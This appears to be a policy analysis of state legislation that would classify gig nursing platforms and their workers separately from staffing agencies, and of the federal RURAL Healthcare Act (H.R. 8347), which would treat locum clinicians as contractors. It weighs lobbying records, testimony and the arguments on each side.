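Many states' rules for staffing agencies already address some of these problems, such as lapsed licenses and contracts that prevent a nursing home from hiring a temporary nurse. Wells told Congress that gig nursing platforms were trying to escape those rules by persuading states that they were a different kind of business. Public records support her account of the lobbying. But only a few of the bills that would set platforms apart from staffing agencies have become law, and some would give platforms new duties.

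### What states require of staffing agencies

During the pandemic, critics accused staffing agencies of price gouging and of sending out workers without proper checks. Colorado, Minnesota, New York and other states responded with new laws. According to Wells and Ustek Spilda, most of these laws require an agency to register every year, name its shareholders and executives, and certify its workers' credentials. It must also report how many people it supplies, what it pays them on average and what it charges facilities. The laws ban noncompete agreements and the fees that some agencies demand when a facility hires one of their nurses.

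If an agency reports that it charges nursing homes an average of $45 an hour for an assistant and pays her $28, officials can see that it keeps $17 for its costs and profit.

Some states go further. Minnesota caps what an agency may charge a nursing home, and Rhode Island requires agencies to carry workers' compensation insurance. Illinois gives agency nurses some protection against dismissal without just cause, and a separate law on temporary labor requires pay and benefits comparable to those of permanent staff doing the same work. *Testimony on Contract Nursing Study* (2024), from North Dakota's association of long-term care facilities (NDLTCA), includes a draft law that would have required agencies to get a license, pay an annual fee of about $2,000 and follow employee overtime and workers' compensation laws.

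The benefit of a separate legal category for a platform therefore depends on the state. In Illinois, a platform could avoid matching permanent workers' pay and benefits, which might save it a lot of money. Where a state requires agencies to treat their workers as employees, a platform that uses contractors may need an exemption to operate at all. Utah has no agency law of this kind, so platforms there had no such requirements to avoid.

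### The seventeen states

For their April 2026 report, Wells and Ustek Spilda worked with Maya Pinto to collect bills, ballot measures and administrative rules from across the country. They compared these with state lobbying registers and recordings of hearings. Wells took from this work the figure she gave Congress of at least seventeen states with such bills since 2022. The report has no methods section, so it's hard to tell how they searched or what they might have missed.

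Of the seventeen states in their own table of measures, only fourteen have bills to define platforms separately. California's entry is a proposed ballot measure that its backers withdrew, and Louisiana's is a set of rules that the health department is still writing. Tennessee's law includes platforms in its definition of a staffing agency, although it allows them to use contractors. The table may also be incomplete, since it omits Massachusetts, where the Legislature's *Bill H.5506* defines a "health care worker platform".

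Wells and Ustek Spilda also counted an "additional" eight states where broader laws already exempt platform work from some rules. Three of these, Iowa, Louisiana and Tennessee, are also among the seventeen, so the total is 22 states rather than 25.

Wells and Ustek Spilda named five companies: CareRev, Clipboard Health, Kare Technologies, Nursa and ShiftKey. They found that at least one of the five had lobbied in each of twelve states, with Clipboard Health listed in six and ShiftKey in five. Their table lists platform lobbying as "unknown" in the remaining five of the seventeen states, including Colorado, where lawmakers gave platforms their broadest exemption from agency rules.

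A lobbying registration shows that a company paid someone to represent it, but often not what that person asked for. For example, four of the companies lobbied in New York on a bill that placed them under the agency rules, and they probably didn't all support it. The evidence is better in states such as Ohio, where the register links companies to a specific bill and their representatives have testified.

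The companies have also lobbied in Washington. ShiftKey reported spending $980,000 from 2023 to 2025, and Clipboard Health reported spending $160,000 in 2025 to lobby on how the law classifies its workers. ShiftKey supports a federal bill under which giving workers portable benefits would not count as evidence that a company is their employer. Wells and Ustek Spilda also describe the STORM Act, a 2025 bill that would let the president deploy contractors from nursing platforms in emergencies and protect the platforms from liability for injuries to patients. They found little about who was behind the bill.

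### What the bills would change

The bills give the platforms names such as "healthcare worker platform" and "healthcare technology platform", but their effects depend mostly on how they define the workers and which laws they exempt the platforms from. The table groups the measures in the April report by effect.

| Effect | Where lawmakers or others proposed it | Where it became law |
|---|---|---|
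| A separate legal category for platforms | Most of the seventeen states | Colorado, Iowa, Utah |
| Contractor status under some or all state employment laws | California, Georgia, Missouri, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin | None |
| No duty to provide workers' compensation | The same six states, though Georgia's committee later removed it, and Rhode Island | None |
| Less reporting to the state than agencies must do | Colorado, Iowa, Rhode Island, Utah and others | Colorado, Iowa, Utah |

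The provisions in the second row would affect nurses most. Pennsylvania's H.B. 1166, for example, would exempt platforms from all state employment laws for people who work less than 32 hours a week, while requiring the platforms to register and report much as agencies do. The sponsors of the Pennsylvania and Illinois bills are Democrats, and many of the other bills have sponsors from both parties. The issue has divided the parties less in the states than it did at the June hearing.

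Bills that exempt platforms only from agency rules usually also describe the nurses as independent contractors. That description legally applies only to the chapter where it appears, but Wells and Ustek Spilda worry that courts and officials will use it when they decide whether a nurse is owed overtime or unemployment benefits. They don't cite a court that has done so, but companies have already used one state's definition to lobby another. Kare, for example, pointed to the definitions in Colorado and Missouri when it asked Kansas legislators to "recognize the labor model" it uses.

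A separate category for platforms can also bring new obligations. Kansas's S.B. 228 would require platforms to provide workers' compensation coverage, give the state their contractors' names and addresses, and accept unannounced inspections. Minnesota's S.F. 1678 would apply the state's cap on nursing home charges to platforms as well as agencies. Wisconsin's bill would have exempted platforms from every state employment law, so grouping it with these bills makes the campaign look more uniform than it is.

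### Georgia: unemployment insurance and injuries at work

Georgia Representative Todd Jones, a Republican, introduced H.B. 991 on 15 January 2026 with sponsors from both parties. Clipboard Health lobbied on it. The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 991* would have taken platform shifts out of both unemployment insurance and workers' compensation. A nurse who ran out of work could not have claimed unemployment benefits based on those shifts, and the platform would not have paid the tax that funds them.

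To qualify, the platform's contract with the nurse had to include seven promises. The company could not:

- dictate her dates, times or minimum hours
- end her contract for declining a shift
- stop her from working through other platforms, except during a shift
- restrict her from taking any other lawful job
- require her to use particular equipment
- control how she does the work
- charge her or the facility a fee if the facility hires her

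The last promise would help nurses like those in Wisconsin who told researchers that CareRev's contracts kept facilities from hiring them. Others would restrict a platform very little. A platform doesn't need to control how a nurse gives medication, because the nursing home does that. It could not end her contract for declining shifts, but it could still lower her score for canceling one and show her fewer shifts afterwards.

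The original bill replaced workers' compensation with occupational accident insurance, a private policy for medical costs or lost wages after an injury. The bill required the platform to provide this insurance but set no minimum coverage.

A House committee then rewrote the bill. The substitute in the Georgia General Assembly's *HB 991* keeps the exemption from unemployment insurance but drops the one from workers' compensation. Injured nurses who met the state's ordinary definition of an employee could therefore still claim workers' compensation. But the committee also removed the requirement to provide accident insurance, so other injured nurses might have no coverage. The April report describes only the original version, although the committee approved its substitute nearly three months earlier.

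LegiList's *HB 991* (2026), a page on a site that tracks legislation, lists the committee's approval on 29 January as the bill's latest action. Georgia's legislature normally finishes in early April and does not carry bills over into a new two-year term, so H.B. 991 has almost certainly died.

On 11 May, Georgia Governor Brian Kemp signed a related bill, H.B. 987. Bloomberg Tax's *Georgia Enables Gig Worker Benefit Funds Without Status Change* (2026) reported that it allows gig companies to pay into workers' portable benefits accounts without the payments counting as a sign of employment. The law removes one piece of evidence that a worker could use to argue that she is an employee, but it doesn't make anyone a contractor.

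### Ohio: a stalled House bill and a Senate version

Ohio's H.B. 277 would go further than Georgia's bill. If a platform met the bill's conditions, a nurse who booked shifts through the app would not be an employee of the platform or the facility under state laws on minimum wage and overtime, the timing of paydays, workers' compensation, unemployment insurance, and income tax. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission, the legislature's research staff, notes that these laws currently use different tests for who is an employee. ShiftKey and Clipboard Health lobbied on the bill.

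H.B. 277 had its first hearing on 4 June 2025. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Commerce and Labor* (2025) lists only the bill's two sponsors, Representatives Craig and Deeter, as witnesses. According to Wells and Ustek Spilda, one sponsor said she did not know whether the workers had workers' compensation coverage, though the bill would remove their right to it.

Senator Susan Manchester, a Republican, introduced a Senate counterpart, S.B. 423, in April 2026. *S.B. 423 Bill Analysis* (Luzzi, 2026) lists fourteen conditions in the bill as introduced. Several resemble Georgia's promises, but Ohio's are stricter on declined shifts, because the platform may not penalize a nurse in any way for turning one down. Another condition is that the nurse can agree to the rate that the facility or platform has set. An employee also agrees to her wage when she accepts a job, so meeting this condition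 is very weak evidence that a nurse is running her own business.

S.B. 423 also includes an exception that keeps a nursing home from avoiding overtime pay by booking its own employees through an app. Contractor status does not apply to a worker who has earned wages from that home in the previous 14 days or is on approved leave from it. Without the exception, a home that employs an assistant for 40 hours a week at $30 an hour could book her through an app for another eight hours at the same rate. She would get $240 for them, instead of the $360 the home would owe her as her employer.

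The Ohio bill could not remove a nurse's federal right to overtime, which depends on the Fair Labor Standards Act, so her most important losses would probably be workers' compensation and unemployment insurance. As in Georgia's original bill, accident insurance would replace workers' compensation, but the Ohio bill would also let the platform meet this requirement by verifying that the nurse had bought her own policy.

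FastDemocracy's *Regards employment status of health care workers for certain laws* (2026), another bill tracker, lists testimony for the Senate bill from ShiftKey, Clipboard Health and two licensed practical nurses. The Ohio Nurses Association, a union, testified as an "interested party" rather than an opponent. On 10 June, the day after Wells spoke in Washington, the health committee amended the bill and the Senate passed it. The vote was unanimous, according to the Ohio Senate's *Senate Passes Manchester Bill Addressing Staffing Shortages for Healthcare Facilities* (2026).

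The Ohio Nurses Association became more critical two weeks later. In *ONA Sets the Record Straight on Senate Bill 423* (2026), it argued that Ohio has enough nurses but can't keep them at the bedside because of understaffing, violence and burnout. It asked legislators to pass safe-staffing bills instead. It also warned about care from people who don't know the unit, but did not mention that the nurses would lose workers' compensation.

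By late November, the bill was still in the House Commerce and Labor Committee, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Senate Bill 423*. Both bills will lapse at the end of December unless the legislature passes them first.

### Utah: light regulation where there was none

Utah's S.B. 228, which became law in 2025, requires platforms to register and sets operating standards for them, much as other states do for staffing agencies. But it doesn't require platforms to report wages and charges for each type of worker. It also defines the workers as independent contractors.

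At a House committee hearing on 4 March 2025, a state senator praised the bill as the "lightest-touch regulation". Nursa's general counsel agreed, in Wells and Ustek Spilda's paraphrase, that the bill was good because it did so little to regulate platforms. He introduced himself as a representative of the "Healthcare Marketplace Coalition", not of Nursa. Wells and Ustek Spilda could find no sign that this coalition existed yet. Legislators should have been able to tell that they were hearing from a company the bill would regulate.

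Still, Utah had no staffing agency rules from which to exempt platforms, so the law increased the state's oversight of them, and "deregulation" is an odd word for that. Nursa gained a legal definition of its workers as contractors and lighter rules than those in many other states.

In February 2026, Utah officials proposed enforcing the law through informal proceedings, which have relaxed rules of evidence and no discovery, the process that requires each side to hand over documents. Wells and Ustek Spilda think this would weaken enforcement. It could if officials needed a company's internal records to prove a violation, but informal cases are also cheaper and quicker to bring. The proposal was pending in April.

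### Where the rules have already changed

Besides Utah, three of the seventeen states had passed laws on platforms by April 2026. Colorado's S.B. 22-210 created rules for staffing agencies in 2022 and exempted contractor-based platforms from all of them. Tennessee brought platforms under its agency rules in 2023. Iowa's 2024 law requires both agencies and platforms to register, but platforms don't have to report wages and charges for jobs funded by Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The state has a particularly good reason to collect those figures because taxpayers help pay for the jobs. Missouri addressed platforms through a health department rule in 2023.

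The other bills had failed or were pending in April. Wisconsin's bill failed when the legislative session ended, and Nevada's, on which CareRev had lobbied, failed in 2023. Nebraska lawmakers added the text of a failed platform bill to the end of a bill about mass layoffs. *Nurses Sound Alarm as 'Uber for Nursing' Apps Push to Deregulate Healthcare* reported that eight states had "already advanced exemption bills", but its list includes Nevada's failed bill and Louisiana's unfinished rules.

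Wells and Ustek Spilda state that a 2021 law exempts platforms from Louisiana's unemployment insurance and that another exempts them from all of West Virginia's worker protection laws. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model bills, has promoted this type of law. Neither law is specific to nursing. West Virginia's sets a single test for separating contractors from employees, which isn't a blanket exemption because nurses who don't meet the conditions for contractors remain employees.

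Six other states passed "marketplace contractor" laws between 2016 and 2022, before the nursing platforms' campaign began. These laws cover app-based work in many industries and may already include nursing, although they were not written with nurses in mind. Arizona's exemptions are among the most far-reaching, covering pay, sick leave, safety, unemployment insurance, workers' compensation and discrimination.

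New York did the opposite in 2025 with S.3355, which put platforms under the state's rules for staffing agencies. The law doesn't describe the platforms' workers as contractors. It may have confirmed existing policy more than it changed it, since the title of a state data report for early 2024 already included "Health Care Technology Platforms".

Wells and Ustek Spilda add that Clipboard Health, Nursa and Kare, which had lobbied in New York, are not operating there under the new rules. They cite the state's register of agencies, which doesn't show whether the companies left because of the law or had ever done much business there. If they did leave, nurses who liked the apps lost an option, and supporters of New York's approach should count that as a drawback.

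### The companies' case

Clipboard calls itself "a labor marketplace". The argument is that an agency chooses a nurse and sends her to a facility, while a platform shows her the available shifts and lets her choose. If the platform only introduces nurses and facilities, it makes little sense to regulate it as the nurses' employer or as the seller of nursing care.

Supporters in state legislatures have made the same case. Wisconsin senator Van Wanggaard, who cosponsored the state's bill, compared platforms to an "online bulletin board" and said a worker is not an employee of a bulletin board. Manchester argued that platforms and workers need clear standards. In the Ohio Senate's *Senator Manchester Introduces Bill Addressing Staffing Shortages for Healthcare Facilities*, she called the platforms "a tool to help connect qualified healthcare professionals with open shifts in real time".

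The bulletin-board comparison doesn't fit because the apps check nurses' licenses, track their locations, score their attendance and send them their pay. A Clipboard Health lobbyist told a Rhode Island committee in January 2026 that the company "doesn't make any payments" and "does not negotiate rates". But in April the company's app was running five-minute auctions called Quick Bid, in which the lowest bid won. The lobbyist also said that payment goes "direct from the employer to the employee", which conflicts with the claim that the nurses are contractors with no employer.

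Wells and Ustek Spilda overstate parts of their reply. They write that workers on these platforms can't negotiate rates, although ShiftKey lets nurses bid and lets facilities reject those bids. They also say that a shift never appears on several apps at once because facilities contract with platforms directly, but a facility could contract with two platforms.

They acknowledge that platforms differ from agencies. Platforms mostly offer single days instead of assignments lasting several weeks, no recruiter helps match the nurse with the facility, and the software can track her more closely. These differences partly support the companies' case for separate rules, but they don't justify weaker ones. A nurse who works at a different facility every few days needs her credentials checked at least as carefully as one who stays for three months.

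The agency rules on registration and credential checks suit a platform as well as an agency. Wage reports should be easier for a platform, because its software already records every shift and payment. A cap on charges could be awkward to apply if facilities set their own rates and raise them at the last minute, though Minnesota's bill would apply one anyway. The main conflict is over workers' compensation and other employers' duties. It depends on whether the nurses are employees, which a definition in an agency law shouldn't settle by itself.

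Representative Rick Gundrum, who sponsored the Wisconsin bill in the lower house, gave a different reason for putting the platforms in a separate category. He told a state advisory council in February 2026 that most platform nurses have other full-time jobs and want to be contractors. He cited no studies. He answered "Correct" when a union representative asked whether the platforms follow the same model as staffing agencies.

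### Unions, nursing homes, insurers and agencies

Unions have opposed the bills most consistently. National Nurses United held a webinar against gig nursing in 2022 and was among the first to compare the platforms' politics with Uber's. Stephanie Bloomingdale of the Wisconsin AFL-CIO told legislators at a hearing that the companies "do not wish to follow our basic employment laws". She feared that hospitals would use gig workers to replace employees and weaken unions. A nursing assistant at the same hearing said she had turned to platform work after the University of Wisconsin's hospital system cut her hours, though she did not say whether gig workers had taken those hours.

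In Wisconsin, an association of more than five hundred long-term care facilities raised concerns, even though facilities are the platforms' customers and some of the bills would also free them from an employer's obligations. Its representative said it was hard to make sure that platform workers were "appropriately trained", and that poor service from them had led to "significant regulatory enforcement incidents" for its members. Inspectors hold nursing homes responsible for the care their residents receive, so homes have good reason to want platforms to screen workers properly.

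At the Nebraska hearing, owners of long-term care homes spoke for the bill because they thought staffing agencies screened workers poorly. According to Wells and Ustek Spilda, no speaker mentioned that the bill also defined platforms as a separate kind of company whose workers are contractors.

Insurance companies and their trade groups also registered against the Wisconsin bill. The bill at first required platforms to maintain accident insurance for each shift, but an amendment let them instead verify that workers had coverage. When someone asked Gundrum whether the excluded workers could buy their own workers' compensation policies, he had no answer.

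Staffing agencies compete with platforms for the same shifts, so they have a commercial reason to want platforms to follow the same rules. But they also oppose some of those rules. In *Written Testimony of Trusted, Inc*, Sliwinski (2026) argued against New York's proposal to cap agencies' rates and profit margins, warning that it would worsen staffing shortages. States could put platforms and agencies on equal terms by loosening the agency rules, but that wouldn't give nurses or officials the information Wells wants.

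### The comparison with Uber

Uber and Lyft started offering rides in private cars without taxi licenses and won over passengers before most states had decided how to regulate them. They told regulators that they were technology companies, not transportation companies. In 2013 California created a new category, the "transportation network company", and a year later Colorado passed the first state law regulating such companies. Dozens of states followed. These laws generally required insurance and background checks but not taxi licenses or regulated fares, and many helped the companies treat drivers as contractors.

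The nursing bills also invent a category and then attach lighter rules to it. The law firm that submitted the 2022 California ballot measure on health workers had also worked on Uber's campaign to keep its drivers as contractors there, according to *California measure would let nurses work as independent contractors* in Becker's Hospital Review. WorkCompCentral's *Bill Would Exempt 'Gig' Nurses From Comp* (2026) described Georgia's H.B. 991 as a health care version of a 2022 law on Uber, Lyft and DoorDash workers. CareRev, Nursa and Kare belong to the Coalition for Workforce Innovation, as do Uber and Amazon.

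But the nursing platforms have been much less successful. After four years, none of the bills to exempt them from state employment laws had passed. One reason may be that their customers are facilities, while Uber's are passengers who vote. Uber could ask its passengers to flood a city council with emails. Wells and Ustek Spilda found no evidence that the nursing companies had made similar appeals to workers or facility managers. The nursing companies also have less money to spend. Uber, Lyft and other gig companies put about $200 million into one California ballot campaign in 2020, while ShiftKey and Clipboard Health reported spending $1.14 million on federal lobbying over three years.

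Health care also gives lawmakers more reasons to be cautious. An Uber driver usually brings a car and works alone, but a gig nurse joins a team and uses the facility's equipment under its supervision, so it is harder to present her as an independent business. Passengers can rate a driver and avoid a bad one next time, but a nursing home resident with dementia can't choose who gives him his medication and may be unable to report a mistake. He depends on the facility and the state to check who is looking after him.

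## H.R. 8347 and whether the case against gig nursing applies to it

The Georgia and Ohio bills list promises a platform would have to make before its nurses counted as contractors. H.R. 8347, the federal bill on locum tenens clinicians, requires much less. It limits work in one place to one year and requires a signed contract.

### The text of the bill

Representative Burgess Owens, a Utah Republican, introduced the bill in April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *RURAL Healthcare Act* (2026) consists of one rule and one definition. Under the rule, a qualified clinician "shall not be considered an employee" of "the entity on behalf of which" she provides temporary care, for the purposes of the FLSA and the NLRA. A clinician qualifies if:

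- she works in one of the listed professions
- she provides that profession's services temporarily, for no more than "one continuous year at a single site of service"
- she has a written contract stating that she will not count as an employee for that work

The list includes nurse practitioners, physician assistants and certified registered nurse anesthetists. For "physician", the bill uses the definitions in two older laws, and a clinician has to fit only one of them. Medicare's definition includes dentists, podiatrists, optometrists and, for limited purposes, chiropractors. The law on injured federal workers adds clinical psychologists. The bill therefore covers several professions besides the doctors its supporters described. It leaves out pharmacists, whom Wolfson wanted to include, and nurse-midwives, although Begay gave the loss of rural maternity care as a reason to pass it. It also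 leaves out registered nurses and nursing assistants.

"Locum tenens" is Latin for holding someone's place, but the bill would apply whether or not the clinician replaces anyone. A hospital could use it to add an anesthetist to a growing surgery department or to cover for one on leave.

The bill's full name is the Reinforcing Underserved, Rural, and Local Healthcare Act, but its text doesn't limit it to rural areas. Mackenzie acknowledged that locums' services "are not limited to rural America" and said that 88 percent of health care organizations use them. According to figures Wolfson cited, rural communities accounted for 27 percent of locum assignments in 2025, so most of the work the bill would affect is outside rural areas.

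### What it would change

The FLSA part of the bill would change little for doctors, who have no right to the federal minimum wage or overtime even as employees. Wolfson argued that locum doctors "often do not need the FLSA's protections". That is true, but it also weakens the case for the bill, because a hospital that would owe a doctor no overtime anyway faces little risk under the FLSA.

Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and nurse anesthetists have more to lose, because they can earn overtime when an employer pays them by the hour. A federal appeals court confirmed this for nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 2006, in a case against the staffing company EmCare. The median nurse practitioner's salary works out to about $62 an hour. If she covers a clinic for 60 hours in a week at that rate, an employer would owe her $4,340 with overtime, but as a contractor she would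 get $3,720. She could ask for about $72 an hour to make up the difference, and in a shortage she might well get it.

The FLSA also contains the Equal Pay Act, which bans paying women less than men for equal work and protects even professionals who have no right to overtime. A locum surgeon who learned that a hospital paid men more could no longer sue it under that act. She might still have a claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which has its own test of who is an employee.

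The right to bargain under the NLRA is less useful to someone who leaves after three months. The bill may affect permanent staff more. If a hospital's nurse anesthetists form a union, the hospital could cover more of their shifts with locums whom the union can't represent.

The bill doesn't change state law or tax law, so it would leave in place some of the protections Omar listed and some of the problems its supporters described.

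| Rule | Who raised it | Would the bill change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal overtime | Omar | Yes, mainly for advanced practice clinicians |
| Federal right to bargain collectively | Omar | Yes |
| Unemployment insurance and workers' compensation | Omar | No, these depend mainly on state law |
| Payroll tax withholding | Wolfson | No, tax law has its own test |
| California's ABC test | Begay, Owens | No |
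| New York's quarterly reports on pay | Begay | No |

The mismatch is greatest for Begay, whose examples of harmful rules were all state rules. After California adopted the ABC test, she said, some clinicians stopped taking assignments there and some agencies stopped offering them. New York makes locum agencies report "regular pay" and "overtime", which don't fit the way contractors charge. She described the bill as "needed federal clarity" where state approaches conflict, but it doesn't override any of them, so a locum nurse practitioner in California would still face the ABC test. Wolfson was more precise, pointing out that the tax-law exemption he also wanted would come from a different bill, H.R. 1160.

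### Hard cases

The bill would not cover a registered nurse who books shifts through ShiftKey, whatever her contract says. Her status would still depend on the tests courts apply now.

H.R. 8347 could cover a nurse practitioner who takes shifts through an app. Nothing in the text depends on how a clinician finds the work, so an eight-hour shift that she won in an auction would qualify if her contract included the required sentence. It would qualify even if the app scored her, could cancel on her without pay and set her rate by a formula she couldn't see. But if she picked up an ordinary nursing shift, she would not be providing "advanced care practitioner services", and the ordinary tests would apply to that shift.

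A clinician who moves to another hospital after a year can start a new year there, even if the same company owns both hospitals. She might also be able to stay at the same hospital. The limit is on a "continuous" year, and the text sets no minimum break, so the hospital could argue that a new year begins after a few weeks away. The legislation-summary site congress.wiki similarly warns that the one-year cap in H.R. 8272, a bill with the same official title, could encourage repeated short contracts.

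Begay's example shows how unclear the bill's one-year limit is. She described a Chicago cardiologist who spends two weeks of every month at a hospital in South Dakota. If each visit counts separately, the bill could cover him for decades. If the whole arrangement counts as one continuous period, he would lose its protection after a year, even though he is the kind of doctor the bill is supposed to keep in place. The ordinary tests would then decide whether he was an employee, perhaps for his earlier work as well, since someone who has stayed too long may no longer fit the bill's definition at all.

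The bill does little to help a clinician who would rather be an employee, because if she refuses to sign the contract, the hospital can refuse to take her. An anesthesiologist with offers from several hospitals could insist on employment, but a newly qualified nurse practitioner in a town with one hospital probably couldn't.

A hospital might also try to turn its permanent staff into contractors, for example by asking a nurse anesthetist to resign and return on an eleven-month contract. Unlike Ohio's S.B. 423, H.R. 8347 has no exception for a facility's own recent employees. A court might still decide that her work wasn't "temporary", a word the bill does not define.

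### The hospital, the staffing firm or both

A locum assignment usually involves a clinician, a hospital and a staffing firm such as CHG. The bill would prevent the clinician from being an employee of "the entity" on whose behalf she provides care, but it doesn't specify whether that entity is the hospital or the staffing firm.

The hospital is the more natural reading, because the patients are the hospital's and she treats them on its behalf. Wolfson also described locums as "not employees of the facilities where they practice". On this reading, the staffing firm could still be her employer under federal law. That would be a serious gap for the firms, because the employer in the Steadfast case was the company that supplied the nurses, not the nursing homes.

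The bill could also be read to include the firm. CHG promises a hospital a cardiologist, so when the cardiologist turns up, she is fulfilling CHG's promise too. The contract that the bill requires may well be with the firm. The bill's title refers to classifying clinicians "as independent contractors", without limiting this to their relationship with one company. And in federal statutes, singular words generally include the plural unless the context indicates otherwise, so "the entity" could mean both the hospital and the firm.

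Supporters probably intend the bill to cover both staffing firms and their customers, since a firm would have less reason to campaign for a law that protected only its customers. A few extra words in the bill would settle the question. Without them, the bill would create uncertainty, though it is meant to end it, until a court ruled on the first lawsuit by a locum nurse practitioner against a staffing firm.

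### The supporters' case

The main argument for the bill is that patients in some places would have no doctor without locums. Palagashvili calculated that metropolitan areas have about 347 doctors for every 100,000 residents, while other areas have 134. Begay reported that nearly 200 rural hospitals have closed since 2005, that 46 percent of the rest lose money and that almost 60 percent no longer deliver babies. If a hospital in that position can't fill a doctor's post, it may have to close a ward.

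Wolfson and Begay both cited the top of the Association of American Medical Colleges' projected range, a national shortage of 13,500 to 86,000 doctors by 2036. The Office of Rep. Burgess Owens' *Rep. Owens Introduces RURAL Healthcare Act to Secure Healthcare Staffing* (2026) gives a higher figure, up to 139,000 by 2033, for doctors and advanced practitioners together. That figure matches the top of the association's 2020 projection, which covered only doctors and which the newer projection replaced.

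All of these figures show a rural gap, but it is mostly a shortage of doctors. Metropolitan areas have 2.6 times as many doctors per person as other areas, and only 1.3 times as many advanced practice clinicians. The FLSA exemption would matter most to advanced practice clinicians, for whom the rural gap is smaller.

CHG found that 71 percent of locum doctors' jobs were in places the federal government designates as short of health professionals. These places include parts of cities, which helps explain why the figure is so much higher than the 27 percent of assignments in rural communities. By Wolfson's count, 108 million Americans, or almost a third of the population, live in areas short of primary care, while Palagashvili put the share at about 20 percent. By either estimate, locums seem to work disproportionately where doctors are scarce. This is good evidence that they are useful, though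 it comes from a company that earns its money by placing them.

The supporters also need to show that locums would stop working if they became employees. Their main evidence is CHG's 2023 survey of 707 locum doctors. Nearly three in four said a forced switch to employment would make them less likely to continue, and only a third said they would probably carry on. The respondents had already chosen to work as contractors, and saying in a survey that they would quit didn't commit them to doing it. Begay didn't report whether the question mentioned pay or benefits, which might have changed the answers. The survey also included only doctors. Still, many locums have another job or could afford to retire, so their threat to leave is more credible than one from someone who depends on the work.

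Palagashvili found that 96.1 percent of self-employed clinicians in the covered professions have health insurance, compared with 98.7 percent of those with ordinary jobs. She used this as evidence that contractors in these professions don't go without benefits. But no federal survey identifies locums, so her self-employed group also includes doctors who own their practices, and they may well outnumber the locums. More than a quarter of the group is 65 or older and so generally eligible for Medicare. The high coverage rate therefore doesn't show that locum work pays enough to buy insurance.

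Palagashvili also suggested that independent work keeps clinicians from retiring, since more than half of the self-employed are 55 or older, compared with about 22 percent of employed clinicians. That is plausible, and Begay described a retired emergency doctor who works three days a week. But older doctors are also more likely to own a practice because they started out when that was the usual career. Palagashvili's figures don't distinguish older doctors who do locum work from those who have run their own clinics for decades.

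Some of the industry's figures about its size are inconsistent. Begay said that about 14 percent of American doctors worked as locums in 2025. With roughly a million doctors in practice, that would be about 140,000 people, far more than the 55,872 that CHG counted for 2024 and close to her estimate of 165,000 doctors who have ever done such work. Wolfson cited another CHG estimate, that locums support 118 million visits a year and "as many as one in three U.S. patients". Dividing the visits by the population gives about a third, but this assumes that each visit is by a different patient. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, puts the industry's size at $9.9 billion.

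Even if locums are essential, the bill would help only if uncertainty about federal law keeps them from working. In their written statements, none of its supporters cited a case in which a federal agency or court had found a locum doctor to be an employee. According to Citizen Portal, witnesses at the hearing agreed that cautious lawyers sometimes advise facilities against using locums. But lawyers who give that advice could be just as worried about state law or taxes, which the bill would not change.

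### Omar's objection to a blanket rule

Omar told the subcommittee that the bill would replace "long-standing legal standards with a blanket rule" that applies "regardless of the realities" of the working relationship. She was right, because a judge can currently look past the contract to how a person works, as the court did for Steadfast's nurses, but the bill would make a clinician's signature decisive once she had met the other conditions.

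Nurse practitioners hired by a staffing firm on Steadfast's terms would today have a strong claim to be employees. If the bill's "entity" includes the staffing firm, the firm's control over them would no longer matter to that claim. The bill would then change the law in this respect, although Begay said it would "protect the status quo".

Supporters could reply that a clear rule has to ignore some facts. If the exemption depended on how much control the hospital had, the hospital's lawyers would again have to weigh factors. But Wolfson himself wanted more conditions than the bill contains. He said a safe harbor should reflect the clinician's autonomy and her free choice of contractor status. Congress could also add a condition that is easy to check, such as a minimum hourly rate or a ban on restricting work for competitors, without making the law much less predictable.

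Omar was less convincing on other points. She said that employment protections help clinicians "earn a living wage", but surgeons are in little danger of earning less than that. She also proposed training programs, loan repayment and targeted investment instead of the bill. These could do more for rural areas in the long run, but training a doctor takes years, which doesn't help a hospital that needs one next month. Congress could do both. Her strongest point about access was that cuts of nearly $1 trillion to Medicaid threaten rural hospitals, and contractor status would do little for a hospital that can't afford any doctor.

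### From gig nurses to locum doctors

Wells never connected gig nursing to H.R. 8347 in her written statement. Omar came closer when she moved from the problems of temporary nurses to the conclusion that Congress should not promote temporary staffing. To count against the bill, the argument needs four premises:

1. Gig nursing harms nurses and patients.
2. Much of this harm comes from treating the nurses as contractors.
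3. Locum doctors and advanced practice clinicians are in a similar position.
4. The bill would make them contractors, or make it harder for them to challenge that status.

The evidence supports part of the claim about harm, but no one has yet measured how gig nursing affects patients. Contractor status explains only some of the problems that gig nurses describe, and the same is true for locums. A locum doctor who can't open the patient records on her first morning has the same problem whether she is a contractor or an employee, and defeating the bill would not give her the orientation that would help.

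The comparison between the two workforces is the weakest part of the argument. A nursing assistant who bids against strangers for $23 an hour has little in common with a cardiologist a hospital has spent seven months trying to recruit. Begay described clinicians who choose assignments to fit around another practice, and no witness gave an example of locums bidding against each other or receiving different rates from an algorithm. Doctors have scarcer qualifications, more savings and usually another job to go back to. A shortage alone doesn't explain the difference, since nursing homes are also short of assistants and still pay them little.

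Nurse practitioners and physician assistants earn far more than Ashley but less than doctors, and a hospital can often choose among several of them. They are the fastest-growing part of the locum workforce. Wolfson cited CHG figures showing that locums filled 1.2 percent of job searches for advanced practice providers in 2020 and 8.1 percent in 2024. If an app auctioned their shifts, Wells's account of pay would apply to them almost unchanged.

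The bill would make contractor status harder to challenge, but only under two federal laws, and many of the clinicians already work as contractors. So Wells's evidence gives Congress reason to worry about overtime for hourly advanced practice clinicians and about future apps, but much less about locum doctors.

### One exemption as a model for the next

The strongest link between the testimony and the bill is that exempting doctors could make it easier to exempt nurses later. The bill would already extend partway into nursing, because it covers nurse practitioners and nurse anesthetists, who are registered nurses with further training. Extending it to other registered nurses would only require adding "registered nurse" to its list.

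One exemption can be used to argue for another, as Begay did in her testimony. She said California's decision to exempt doctors but not advanced practice clinicians was unfair and had caused patients to lose their providers. Wolfson would extend the bill to pharmacists. The Institute for the American Worker, where he is a fellow, also supports the Modern Worker Empowerment Act, which would change the definition of a contractor for workers in general. Kare has already used one state legislature's definition of a nursing platform to lobby another.

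But exemptions don't always spread. When California later exempted more occupations, it kept registered nurses under the ABC test. The bill's supporters also rely on reasons that apply poorly to gig nurses. A legislator could argue that high pay and scarce skills justify an exemption for anesthesiologists but not for nursing assistants. The staffing firms Owens quoted in support, CHG and Fusion Healthcare Staffing, are in the locum business rather than gig nursing.

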